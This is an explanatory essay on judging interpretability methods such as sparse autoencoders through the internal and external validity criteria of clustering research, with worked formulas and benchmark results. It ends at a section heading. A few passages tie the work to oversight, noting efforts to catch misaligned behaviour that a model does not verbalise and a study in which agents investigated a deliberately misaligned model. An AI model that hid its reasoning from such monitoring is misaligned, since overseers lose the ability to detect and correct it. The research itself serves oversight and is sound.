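# Internal and External Validity Criteria for Judging Interpretability Methods

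## Learned features, clusters and three ways to judge them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many interpretability methods break the network's internal numbers into simpler parts, in the hope that each part corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as a language, a topic or a sign that the user is upset. Researchers want these parts partly for oversight, which means checking and correcting an AI system. But nobody has a list of what a network really represents to check the parts against, so it is hard to say whether one set of parts is better than another. Researchers who study clustering, the sorting of unlabelled items into groups, have faced the same difficulty for four decades. Their findings about which scores agree with known answers are relevant to the scores now used for neural networks.

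### Activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network computes an activation for each token, a vector that can be thousands of numbers long. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron, silence or stimulate any of them, and test how the network responds. However, they don't know what the numbers mean.

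A neuron, which supplies one number in the list, need not have a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each property has its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. These combinations can overlap without much confusion because only a few of the properties are present in any one piece of text. A feature is a property that the network is thought to represent, and researchers look for directions in the activations that match features.

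### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. It rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent, with a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. An encoder works out how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder adds up the results. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two steps in what is now a standard form, here with the most common choice of nonlinearity:

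$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, a vector of $n$ numbers, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is its reconstruction.
- $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ holds the firing strengths of the $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$.
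- $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Row $i$ is the pattern to which latent $i$ responds.
- $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $m$ offsets. A negative offset keeps a latent silent until the match with its pattern is strong enough.
- $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces every negative number with zero.
- $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Column $i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds, and the columns together make up the dictionary.
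- $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed list of $n$ numbers that the decoder adds to every reconstruction.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make a loss as small as possible on average over a very large number of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses a loss with two terms, which in the present notation is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1 .$$

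The first term, the squared error, is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the firing strengths, where the researcher sets $\lambda$ in advance. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything meaningful. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser firing and a worse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues keep every direction in the dictionary at length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making the firing sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

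The penalty can give one combined latent a lower loss than two separate ones. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly, either by firing the first latent at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or by firing the third alone at strength 5. The squared error is zero both times, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the pair and $5\lambda$ for the single latent, so the single latent has the lower loss. With $\lambda = 1$, firing the third latent at only 4.5 lowers the total loss from 5 to 4.75, even though it leaves a squared error of 0.25. If the first direction stands for Arabic, the second for poetry and the third for Arabic poetry, the combined latent has the lower loss whether or not the network represents the two properties separately.

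Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and the one they studied most closely has 4,096 latents. One of these fires on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired at a strength above 5. It missed some Arabic, such as certain instances of the prefix "al-", where a second latent fired instead. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the network got worse at predicting Arabic text. This check was independent because the dictionary's training had not used the network's output. The neuron with the most similar firing pattern to the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

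This is good evidence about one latent, but that latent is unusually easy to test. Arabic characters occupy known blocks of the Unicode standard, so a program can label every token as Arabic or not. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked such examples because they were easy to analyse, and that most latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, can't be tested so simply. They also looked for a single number that would show whether training had worked for the dictionary as a whole, but found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, based on the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, could be better for a run with hundreds of latents active at once than for a sparser run. Instead, they read examples by eye, counted how often latents fired, checked the reconstruction error, and practised on toy models whose features they had built in.

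Researchers have since disputed the need to learn a dictionary at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, when positive and negative firing are treated separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that bigger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed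 about twenty times as many as the smallest. Plain neurons need no extra training and are now a serious candidate alongside learned dictionaries.

### Clustering

A clustering method divides items into groups so that similar items end up together, without any labels to learn from. The best-known method, k-means, represents each item as a point, that is, a list of numbers. The user chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. In doing so it reduces the sum of squared errors, which Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, writes as

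$$\mathrm{SSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}(x_i, c_{a(i)})^2 .$$

Here $N$ is the number of points, $x_i$ is the $i$-th point, $a(i)$ is the number of its group, $c_{a(i)}$ is the centre of that group, and dist is the distance between $x_i$ and $c_{a(i)}$. SSE closely resembles the first term of the SAE loss, and k-means is in effect an autoencoder that allows only one active latent per item. As with the SAE loss, a low value leaves uncertainty. It means that the points lie near their centres, but, as Fränti notes, it does not show whether the algorithm found the correct groups or whether the data contain any groups.

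### Internal criteria, external criteria and usefulness

Clustering researchers classify tests by where their information comes from. An internal criterion is a score computed only from the data and the method's output, such as the SSE. The usual internal criteria for an SAE are explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, and L0, the average number of latents active at once. An external criterion compares the output with information that the method did not use, usually labels. Sometimes the labels are ground truth (the correct answer), which researchers know for certain only when they built the data from it. More often, as Aggarwal's textbook chapter *Cluster Analysis* explains, they are class labels that stand in for the true groups. Clustering researchers call a formula of either kind a validity index.

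The third test is usefulness: how much a method improves results on a stated task over the best alternative without it.

Suppose a library inherits ten thousand books with no record of their subjects, and a program sorts them onto shelves by the words they share. An internal criterion would compare the vocabulary overlap between books on the same shelf with the overlap between books on different shelves, using only the books and their placement. If the librarian later found the previous owner's catalogue, an external criterion would be how often two books on the same shelf had the same subject code. To measure usefulness, the librarian would give visitors something to find and time them.

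These tests can easily disagree. The program might shelve the Polish books separately from the Spanish ones. The internal score would be excellent, because books in the same language share far more words than books in different languages, but agreement with the subject codes would be poor. The arrangement would suit a visitor who reads only Polish but not an engineer who wants everything on bridges, so usefulness has to be judged for a stated task and against a stated alternative. If the shelves cut the engineer's search from twenty minutes to ten but a text search on a computer takes two, the shelves are not useful for that task.

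The choice of baseline matters just as much for neural networks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their usefulness for this oversight task therefore depends largely on whether the overseer already has labelled examples of the harm.

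Clustering researchers disagree about how much weight usefulness deserves. *Cluster Analysis* concludes that success in a specific application is often the only true measure of a clustering. Fränti gives it less weight, because clustering is usually one component of a larger system and rarely the critical one. In older voice-recognition systems, which used clustering to model a speaker's voice, the choice of algorithm made only a marginal difference to recognition, and it was enough to avoid the worst algorithm and the smallest model. This is a fair objection if the goal is to understand the algorithms, but someone who only has to choose one can still use the finding that most do equally well, and pick the one that needs the least computation.

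### The other meaning of internal and external validity

In experimental design, "internal" and "external" mean something else. A drug trial has internal validity if the drug caused the difference between treated and untreated patients, rather than a confounding factor such as healthier patients having chosen the treatment. It has external validity if the result holds for other patients and hospitals.

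Writers on machine-learning benchmarks mostly follow this second usage. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) defines internal validity as freedom from confounding and external validity as generalisation to real-world performance. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses "internal validity" a little more loosely to mean the reliability of the measurement, and counts wrong labels and too few test examples as threats to it. *Making Intelligence* (2022) uses "external validity" to mean relating a study's findings to phenomena outside its dataset.

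The clustering terms describe where a score gets its information, and the experimental terms describe which conclusions a study can support, so one classification doesn't determine the other. Agreement with the old catalogue is an external criterion, but it may have little external validity because it doesn't show that the program would sort another library well. Measuring an SAE's reconstruction error on a kind of text absent from its training uses an internal criterion to investigate external validity.

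### Choosing a method without an answer key

The choice between methods has become more pressing as interpretability becomes part of everyday safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated reader to inspect. Researchers have to choose a method for studying those hidden computations, and if nobody knows a network's true features, they need to decide which measurable scores to trust.

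*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes how researchers currently develop SAE designs through small comparisons based on proxy scores, with later work building on whichever variant won. If the scores rank SAEs badly, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements. Chanin sets five criteria for a good score: it should track ground-truth quality where that is available, rise during training, stay stable when the evaluation is rerun with a new random seed, separate SAEs by more than its own noise, and give the same ranking under interchangeable settings. Quality here means how well the latents' directions align with meaningful features, so a score could meet all five criteria and still favour a dictionary that does not help catch a misbehaving model.

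Trusting a score for oversight thus assumes that the score tracks the features and that having the features helps with the task. Researchers can test usefulness directly without settling whether the score tracks the features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to turn activations into written descriptions and back, and rewarded it only for accurate reconstruction, an internal criterion. They then gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents outperformed the baselines.

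## How internal clustering scores fared against known labels

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system proved useful after training on an internal criterion, but one success doesn't show how far researchers can rely on such criteria. Internal criteria have been tested for much longer in clustering. Since the 1980s, researchers have built data sets with known groups, run clustering algorithms on them, and checked whether the results that scored best on internal indices were also the closest to the known groups. For the better indices, this has been true far more often than expected by chance, but which index performed best has varied with the algorithm, the data and even the way of testing.

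### The silhouette and the adjusted Rand index

A partition is a complete division of a set of points into groups. The silhouette, a popular internal index, compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. For point $i$, let $w_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group. Let $b_i$ be its average distance to the members of another group, taking whichever group makes that average smallest. The silhouette of a partition of $N$ points is

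$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{b_i - w_i}{\max(w_i,\, b_i)} .$$

The silhouette score lies between -1 and 1. A value near 1 means points are much closer to their own group than to any other, and a negative value means they tend to be closer to another group. A point alone in its group counts as 0.

The adjusted Rand index is an external index, which compares a partition with the labels one pair of points at a time. The partition and the labels agree on a pair if both put the two points together or both keep them apart. The plain Rand index, $R$, is the share of pairs on which they agree. Even a random partition agrees with the labels on some pairs, so the adjusted version subtracts what chance would give. Gurrutxaga, Muguerza and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Standard Methodology to Evaluate Internal Cluster Validity Indices*, write it in a form equivalent to

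$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E[R]}{1 - E[R]} ,$$

where $E[R]$ is the average of $R$ over random partitions with the same group sizes. A perfect match scores 1, chance scores 0, and anything worse than chance is negative.

Suppose the points (0, 0) and (10, 0) have the label A, and (0, 3) and (10, 3) have the label B. The four points are the corners of a wide, low rectangle. If a partition splits them into left and right pairs, (0, 0) is 3 away from the other point in its cluster and, on average, 10.22 away from the two points on the right. Its silhouette value is (10.22 - 3)/10.22, or 0.71. The other three points have the same value by symmetry, so the silhouette of the whole partition is also 0.71. If the partition follows the labels instead, (0, 0) is 10 away from the other point in its cluster and, on average, 6.72 away from the points in the other cluster, so the silhouette is (6.72 -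 10)/10, or -0.33.

The adjusted Rand index ranks the two partitions in the opposite order. Four points make six pairs. The left/right split agrees with the labels only on the two diagonal pairs, which both partitions separate, so $R$ is 1/3. Four points can be divided into two pairs in three ways, which give $R$ values of 1, 1/3 and 1/3, so $E[R]$ is 5/9. The adjusted index is therefore (1/3 - 5/9)/(1 - 5/9), or -0.5, for the left/right split and 1 for the partition that follows the labels.

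Both calculations are correct. The silhouette is higher for groups whose members lie close together, and these labels depend on the coordinate in which the points barely differ. Changing the units would reverse the result without changing the labels. Recording the second coordinate in millimetres instead of centimetres would make its values ten times larger, giving the labelled partition a silhouette of 0.68 and the left/right split one of -0.31.

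### Three ways to test an internal index

To test an internal index, researchers take data with known groups and run a clustering algorithm several times, asking for two groups, then three, and so on. They score each resulting partition with the index. Researchers have compared these scores with the known groups in three ways.

In the oldest test, an index succeeds if its top-scoring partition has as many groups as the data really contain. The test checks only the number of groups, so a partition can pass with the wrong members in each group. In the example above, the left/right split has the highest silhouette of any possible grouping of the four points. It also has the correct number of groups, two, so the silhouette would pass even though this split agrees with the labels less than expected by chance.

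The same test can penalise an index for a sensible choice. Gurrutxaga and colleagues ran k-means ten times on each of ten data sets, and in 68 of the 100 runs the candidate grouping with the right number of groups was not the one closest to the truth. They call an index's correct answers in such runs "lucky guesses". In one data set, a T-shaped group had its trunk inside a U-shaped group, and k-means cannot separate the two. The Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, gave the right number of groups in seven of the ten runs on this data set, but its top-scoring candidate was the closest to the true groups in only one.

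They proposed a different test, in which an index succeeds if the candidate it scores highest is also the one that an external index places closest to the labels. Under this test, the average success rate of the seven indices they studied rose from 25.0% to 46.3%, and two indices overtook Calinski–Harabasz, which had been first.

Testing whether an index picks the best partition is closer to what a user wants, but the test treats a near miss and a terrible choice alike and ignores every candidate except the winner. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) describes a data set where this matters. Both the silhouette and the Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between points in different groups by the largest distance between points in the same group, gave their best score to the true partition. The paper also compared both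 with the Jaccard index, an external index that ignores pairs of points separated by both the partition and the labels. Across all the candidates, the correlation with the Jaccard index was 0.77 for the silhouette and 0.04 for the Dunn index.

If the algorithm had never produced the true partition, as often happens, the silhouette's next-best-scoring partition would have had a Jaccard value close to 0.9, while the Dunn index's would have been below 0.6. One plausible reason is that the Dunn index depends on just two distances, so many other points can change clusters with little effect on it.

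The third test therefore uses the whole list of candidates and measures the correlation between their internal and external scores. *Relative clustering validity criteria* (Vendramin, Campello and Hruschka, 2010) introduced it as an alternative or complement to the older tests. It gives credit for near misses and penalises an index that can identify only a perfect answer. But it relies on the external index ordering every candidate correctly, and the result depends on which candidates are in the list.

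On one of Simpson and colleagues' test data sets, the Ratkowsky–Lance index had a correlation of 0.93 with the Jaccard index, although its value mostly just fell as the number of groups rose. Ratkowsky–Lance divides a measure of how much of the variation lies between groups, which cannot exceed 1, by the square root of the number of groups. Its value therefore cannot exceed 0.5 for four groups or 0.2 for 25, however good the partition is. If the data have two true groups and the candidate partitions have between 2 and 25, nearly all the candidates have too many groups, and they usually get worse as more are added. A score based only on the number of groups could therefore correlate very well with the Jaccard index without using the data at all.

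Simpson and colleagues exposed the problem by calculating the correlation separately for candidates with fewer groups than the best one and for those with more. Across their main collection of data sets, the correlation for the Ratkowsky–Lance index averaged -0.26 on candidates with too few groups and 0.89 on those with too many. For the silhouette, the averages were 0.75 and 0.74.

The results also depend on the type of correlation. Vendramin and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two scores follow a straight line. Calinski–Harabasz did poorly on this measure because its values rise along a steep curve as partitions improve. It came close to the top when Simpson and colleagues used a rank correlation, which measures how well two scores agree on the order of items, on a scale from -1 to 1.

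### The benchmarks from 1985 to 2013

Milligan and Cooper (1985), in *An Examination of Procedures for Determining the Number of Clusters in a Data Set*, tested whether 30 rules could find the right number of groups. They used four hierarchical algorithms and 108 artificial data sets, each with two to five clearly separated groups. A hierarchical algorithm starts with every point in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups, so the user needs a rule for when to stop. Some rules worked fairly well and others poorly, with Calinski–Harabasz doing best. The manual for the statistics program Stata still lists it and the Duda–Hart index among the best rules from the study.

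Lucky guesses were probably rare here. Gurrutxaga and colleagues note that in about 95% of the 432 combinations of data set and algorithm, the candidate with the right number of groups was the best one. This was possible because the groups were so distinct. An index that fails on such easy data is probably poor, but one that succeeds may still fail on harder data. Milligan and Cooper themselves warned that some rules' performance might depend on the data.

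Vendramin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 40 criteria, 1,080 data sets, five algorithms and 962,928 partitions. According to Simpson and colleagues, the strongest performers overall were the silhouette, Calinski–Harabasz, point-biserial and PBM indices. Ratkowsky–Lance had one of the highest correlations even though it was poor at picking the best candidate. The later analysis traced that correlation to the number of groups.

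In *An extensive comparative study of cluster validity indices*, Arbelaitz, Gurrutxaga and colleagues (2013) tested how often 30 internal indices picked the best partition. They used 720 artificial data sets, three clustering algorithms and three external indices, which made 6,480 test cases for each internal index. The silhouette was the only index to succeed in more than half of the cases, at just over 50%. Calinski–Harabasz and a variant of the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the width of groups with the distance between their centres, both exceeded 45%. Each case had at least 13 candidate partitions, so random guessing would have succeeded less than 8% of the time.

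Success rates fell sharply when the data became harder to cluster. The average over all 30 indices was 52.9% when groups were well separated and 17.6% when they overlapped. Adding 10% of random noise points cut the average to about a third. The average also fell from 50.2% with two true groups to 24.8% with eight. Statistical tests found no significant differences among the ten best indices.

Arbelaitz and colleagues also used 20 real data sets, with class labels in place of known groups. The silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz indices both ranked lower than they had on the artificial data. The three external indices had given very similar results on the artificial data, but on the real data average success was 39.1% with one, 31.1% with the Jaccard index and only 10.0% with the adjusted Rand index. Class labels may not match the natural groups in the data, so it is hard to tell how much of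 this was due to flaws in the internal indices.

### The 2025 benchmark

Simpson and colleagues generated 16,177 new data sets with between 2 and 50 groups, between 2 and 200 dimensions, and up to 1,000 points. Some included slightly overlapping groups, groups of unequal size or random noise. They also reused 972 of Vendramin and colleagues' data sets, in which the groups are compact and well separated. They ran eight clustering algorithms on the data and scored the resulting clusterings with 26 internal indices. They also ranked the clusterings by each of six external indices, including the adjusted Rand index, and added up the ranks to reduce the influence of any single index.

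The table gives results for nine of the 26 indices. "Best pick" is how often an index gave its top score to the candidate that came first in the external ranking.

| Index | What it compares | Best pick, easy data | Best pick, varied data | Mean rank correlation, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | Distance to own group and to the nearest other group | 79.6% | 57.2% | 0.69 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | Spread between groups and within them | 83.2% | 57.1% | 0.66 |
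| Wemmert–Gançarski | Distance to own centre and to the nearest other centre | 81.6% | 55.7% | 0.60 |
| WB | The same two spreads as Calinski–Harabasz, in a different formula | 77.2% | 55.1% | 0.66 |
| DBCV | Density inside groups and in the gaps between them | 79.6% | 54.5% | 0.62 |
| Point-biserial | Distances of pairs in the same group and in different groups | 64.0% | 52.3% | 0.66 |
| CDbw | Density and spread around several points in each group | 26.5% | 43.0% | 0.64 |
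| Dunn | Smallest gap between groups and largest width of a group | 63.2% | 39.7% | 0.10 |
| Ratkowsky–Lance | Variation between groups, divided by the square root of their number | 21.7% | 16.3% | 0.09 |

The first six indices in the table did best overall. Most lists had 24 or more candidates, so random guessing would have found the best one about 4% of the time. Success rates above 50% therefore show that these indices carry information about the true groups, but they were wrong in more than 40% of cases on the varied data. An index's rank on the easy data was also a poor predictor of its rank on the varied data. The AUCC index came second on the easy collection, with 81.7%, and eleventh on the varied one, with 44.6%.

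These figures may somewhat overstate how well the indices perform. Simpson and colleagues left out 11.5% of the lists because no candidate in them reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.6. No index could have found a good partition in those lists, but the researchers acknowledge that excluding them could introduce some bias. A user without labels can't recognise such a list and will choose a candidate from it anyway.

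Even the strong indices sometimes failed systematically. On a data set with two groups and 200 dimensions, Calinski–Harabasz ordered the candidates correctly up to 13 groups. Beyond that, it gave better and better scores to worsening partitions, an error that a user who stopped at 13 groups would have missed.

### Which index suits which algorithm and data

The algorithm that produced the candidates affected the indices more than any property of the data did. The next table lists the three indices with the highest mean rank correlation for each algorithm, again on the varied data.

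| Algorithm | How it forms groups | Three best indices |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Assigns points to the nearest of $k$ centres | Silhouette (0.67), point-biserial (0.65), CDbw (0.64) |
| Single linkage | Merges the groups with the closest pair of points | CDbw (0.88), DBCV (0.82), WB (0.77) |
| Average linkage | Merges the groups with the smallest average distance | CDbw (0.82), point-biserial (0.72), Calinski–Harabasz (0.71) |
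| Complete linkage | Merges the groups whose farthest members are closest | CDbw (0.76), point-biserial (0.68), silhouette (0.63) |
| Ward | Merges the groups that add least to the squared error | Silhouette (0.67), point-biserial (0.59), CDbw (0.57) |
| Gaussian mixture | Fits a set of bell-shaped clouds | Point-biserial (0.61), Calinski–Harabasz (0.58), DBCV (0.58) |
| Spectral | Maps the similarities between points, then runs k-means | WB (0.80), silhouette (0.78), Tau (0.77) |
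| HDBSCAN* | Finds dense regions and can leave stray points out | Silhouette (0.88), Wemmert–Gançarski (0.88), point-biserial (0.85) |

CDbw was best for three of the eight algorithms, although it was not among the six best overall. Its correlation fell to 0.44 for spectral clustering, where Tau, fourteenth overall, came third. *Determination of the Number of Clusters in a Data Set* reports that the performance of an older rule, the cubic clustering criterion, also depended on the clustering algorithm. The rule recovered the true number of groups more accurately than its rivals when researchers paired it with Ward's method or mixture models.

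The data mattered too. Overlap between groups did the most damage, and noise came second. Where groups overlapped, the silhouette's mean correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.69 over all the varied data. Simpson and colleagues recommend an index for a type of data if it was among the three best there:

| Type of data | Three best indices |
|---|---|
| Overlapping groups | WB, Wemmert–Gançarski, silhouette |
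| Random noise | Silhouette, DBCV, Wemmert–Gançarski |
| Up to 25 dimensions | Silhouette, CDbw, Calinski–Harabasz |
| More than 25 dimensions | WB, DBCV, silhouette |
| Up to 10 groups | Silhouette, CDbw, Calinski–Harabasz |
| More than 10 groups | WB, point-biserial, Wemmert–Gançarski |
| Tightly packed groups | Point-biserial, silhouette, CDbw |
| Loosely packed groups | WB, silhouette, Calinski–Harabasz |
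| Balls of even density (uniform) | Calinski–Harabasz, silhouette, point-biserial |
| Balls with a dense centre (Gaussian) | Silhouette, WB, CDbw |
| Balls with a dense centre and more distant points (logistic) | Silhouette, WB, Wemmert–Gançarski |

The silhouette is the safest general choice on this evidence, since it ranks outside the top three only for data with more than ten groups. The table is hard to use for a more precise choice because the number of dimensions is the only one of these properties that a user can read directly from unlabelled data. Users always know which algorithm they ran, so Simpson and colleagues advise them to match the index to the algorithm and to consult several good indices instead of one. A natural extension is to fit a regression that predicts an external score from several internal ones.

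All the groups in the study were roughly ball-shaped, so it provides little evidence on whether the recommendations hold for long, curved or branching groups. Density-based indices such as DBCV suit irregular shapes in theory, but this benchmark did not test that. Gurrutxaga and colleagues tried seven older indices on the irregular shapes in the T-and-U data set, with ten runs each, and only one of the 70 attempts picked the candidate closest to the truth. The result is a weak hint of how those indices handle such shapes, because all the candidates came from k-means, which could not have found the true groups.

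### When every partition has the same number of groups

Much of an index's success may come from favouring partitions with roughly the right number of groups. To remove this advantage, Simpson and colleagues pooled the results of all eight algorithms and compared only partitions with the same number of groups. When that number was correct, the best indices still picked the best partition more than half the time, with point-biserial first at 59.7% and the silhouette at 55.5%. The silhouette's success rate fell to 34.0% when the number was 30% too low and to 38.7% when it was 30% too high.

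Point-biserial also had the highest rank correlations in this comparison, at 0.86 for the correct number of groups, but a further experiment cast doubt on that result. Simpson and colleagues degraded the true groups in controlled steps, so they knew the order of quality without an external index. In one version they merged true groups, starting with the most similar. In the other they split them, starting with the largest. With the number of groups fixed, point-biserial had a correlation with the known order of only 0.54 for merged groups and 0.09 for split groups.

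The external indices did even worse on the merged groups. The adjusted Rand index had a mean correlation with the known order of -0.07 on the merged groups and 0.18 on the split groups. It counts pairs and ignores distance, so merging two neighbouring groups lowers its score exactly as much as merging two groups of the same sizes at opposite ends of the data. Simpson and colleagues had anticipated this problem and, in the pooled comparison, gave extra weight to CDistance, an external index that accounts for distance. But point-biserial had a correlation of 0.96 with CDistance on the merged groups, which suggests that it ranked first partly because it resembles the measure used to evaluate it.

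The results were more reassuring when the number of groups varied. All the external indices reproduced the known order perfectly, and Calinski–Harabasz and WB correlated with it at 0.94 or higher. The main rankings in the benchmark therefore don't seem to be a by-product of the external indices, at least for simple errors of merging and splitting groups. Faults in the labels themselves are a separate problem, though data built from known groups largely avoid it.

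### Each index contains a definition of a good cluster

Internal indices disagree with labels, and with one another, mainly because each contains its own definition of a good cluster. The Calinski–Harabasz index is the clearest case. For $N$ points in $k$ groups it is

$$\mathrm{CH} = \frac{B/(k-1)}{\mathrm{SSE}/(N-k)} ,$$

where SSE is the sum of squared errors that k-means reduces. $B$ is the spread between groups, found by multiplying each group's size by the squared distance from its centre to the centre of all the data, and adding up the results. For any given data set, $B$ and SSE always add up to the same total, so lowering one raises the other. If $k$ is fixed, the partition with the lowest SSE must therefore have the highest Calinski–Harabasz value. Scoring k-means with this index largely repeats the test that k-means has already tried to pass.

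In the four-point example, the left/right split has an SSE of 9 and a Calinski–Harabasz value of 22.2, while the labelled partition has an SSE of 100 and a value of 0.18. K-means can still stop at the labelled partition, because every point is nearer to the centre of its own labelled group than to the other centre. Users normally run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest SSE. Here they would discard the correct partition for one that also has a better Calinski–Harabasz value.

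Density-based indices instead define a cluster as a crowded region with emptier space around it. This may explain why CDbw and DBCV did so well with single linkage, which builds groups by linking neighbouring points, regardless of how far the group extends. For single linkage, the silhouette had a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.88 for CDbw.

An index that shares an algorithm's definition of a cluster is not necessarily the best measure of that algorithm's results. Arbelaitz and colleagues found that Calinski–Harabasz was the best index for k-means, but it came seventh in Simpson and colleagues' larger study. DBCV was only fourth for HDBSCAN*, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, perhaps because the groups were ball-shaped and a distance-based index could detect them just as well. Simpson and colleagues did not try to explain why particular indices behave as they do, so these explanations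 are based on the formulas and have not been directly tested by experiment.

The effect is easier to see when someone uses an index to choose between algorithms. *From A-to-Z Review of Clustering Validation Indices* (Hassan, Tayfor and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study that compared six algorithms using four internal indices. None allowed a fair comparison. Some favoured ball-shaped groups, some gave high scores to very unequal partitions, and some were sensitive to points that an algorithm had set aside as noise. Running k-means was enough to get high silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz values. Using explained variance to compare a sparse autoencoder with a method trained for another purpose has the same problem, because the autoencoder's training directly improves the score.

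## Why agreement with labels can also mislead

Labels seem to remove this unfairness because they don't come from any algorithm's definition of a cluster. In *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings*, Färber, Günnemann and colleagues (2010) agree that comparison with a known answer is the fairest test available, but they object to using class labels as that answer. Most labelled real data comes from classification research, where people label items so that programs can learn to predict the labels. Clustering researchers then borrow the labels and treat each class as a cluster.

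This use of labels depends on four assumptions:

1. The labels mark real groups, so items with the same label belong together and items with different labels don't.
2. Those groups are visible in the numbers that the algorithm receives.
3. No other grouping of the same items is equally good.
4. The agreement formula gives higher scores only to partitions that resemble the labels more closely.

If all four conditions hold, low agreement means the algorithm did badly. Otherwise, the fault could lie with the labels, the data or the formula. High agreement is easier to interpret because an algorithm is very unlikely to reproduce badly matched labels by accident (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2022, *Sanity Check for External Clustering Validation Benchmarks using Internal Validation Measures*).

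### Labels that do not match the groups in the data

Even correct labels can match the clusters in the data poorly. *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets* (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "vehicle" class that contains both buses and cars, whose images may form two separate clusters. Leopards and cheetahs have different labels but look so alike that their images may form one cluster. Outliers cause a further problem because classification data normally gives every item a label, however unusual, so an algorithm that correctly sets outliers aside gets a lower score.

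Färber and colleagues found many such mismatches in Pendigits, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It describes each digit with 16 numbers, the coordinates of eight pen positions, and has ten classes, one per digit. But some people start a 9 in the upper right corner and others start it lower down, so the 9s form two groups. Many 3s and 9s end in the same round curve, so an algorithm that uses only the last few pen positions will group them together. The researchers went through the data by hand and found almost 30 groups.

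An algorithm could score much lower for finding groups within the labelled classes. Suppose that each of ten equally large classes consists of three equally large groups, and an algorithm finds all 30 groups without error. In a large data set, its adjusted Rand index would be only 0.47, because it separates two thirds of the pairs of data points that share a label.

In other cases, the data don't capture the distinction between the classes. ALOI contains 110,250 photographs of 1,000 objects, each its own class. Färber and colleagues summarised the colours in each photograph using only seven ranges of hue, then clustered the summaries with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. One cluster contained a can of red play dough and a can of yellow play dough, whose summaries were almost identical. A more detailed colour summary could separate them. The low agreement with the labels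 reflects how the researchers described the photographs, so changing the clustering algorithm would not have helped much.

### How many benchmark data sets are suitable

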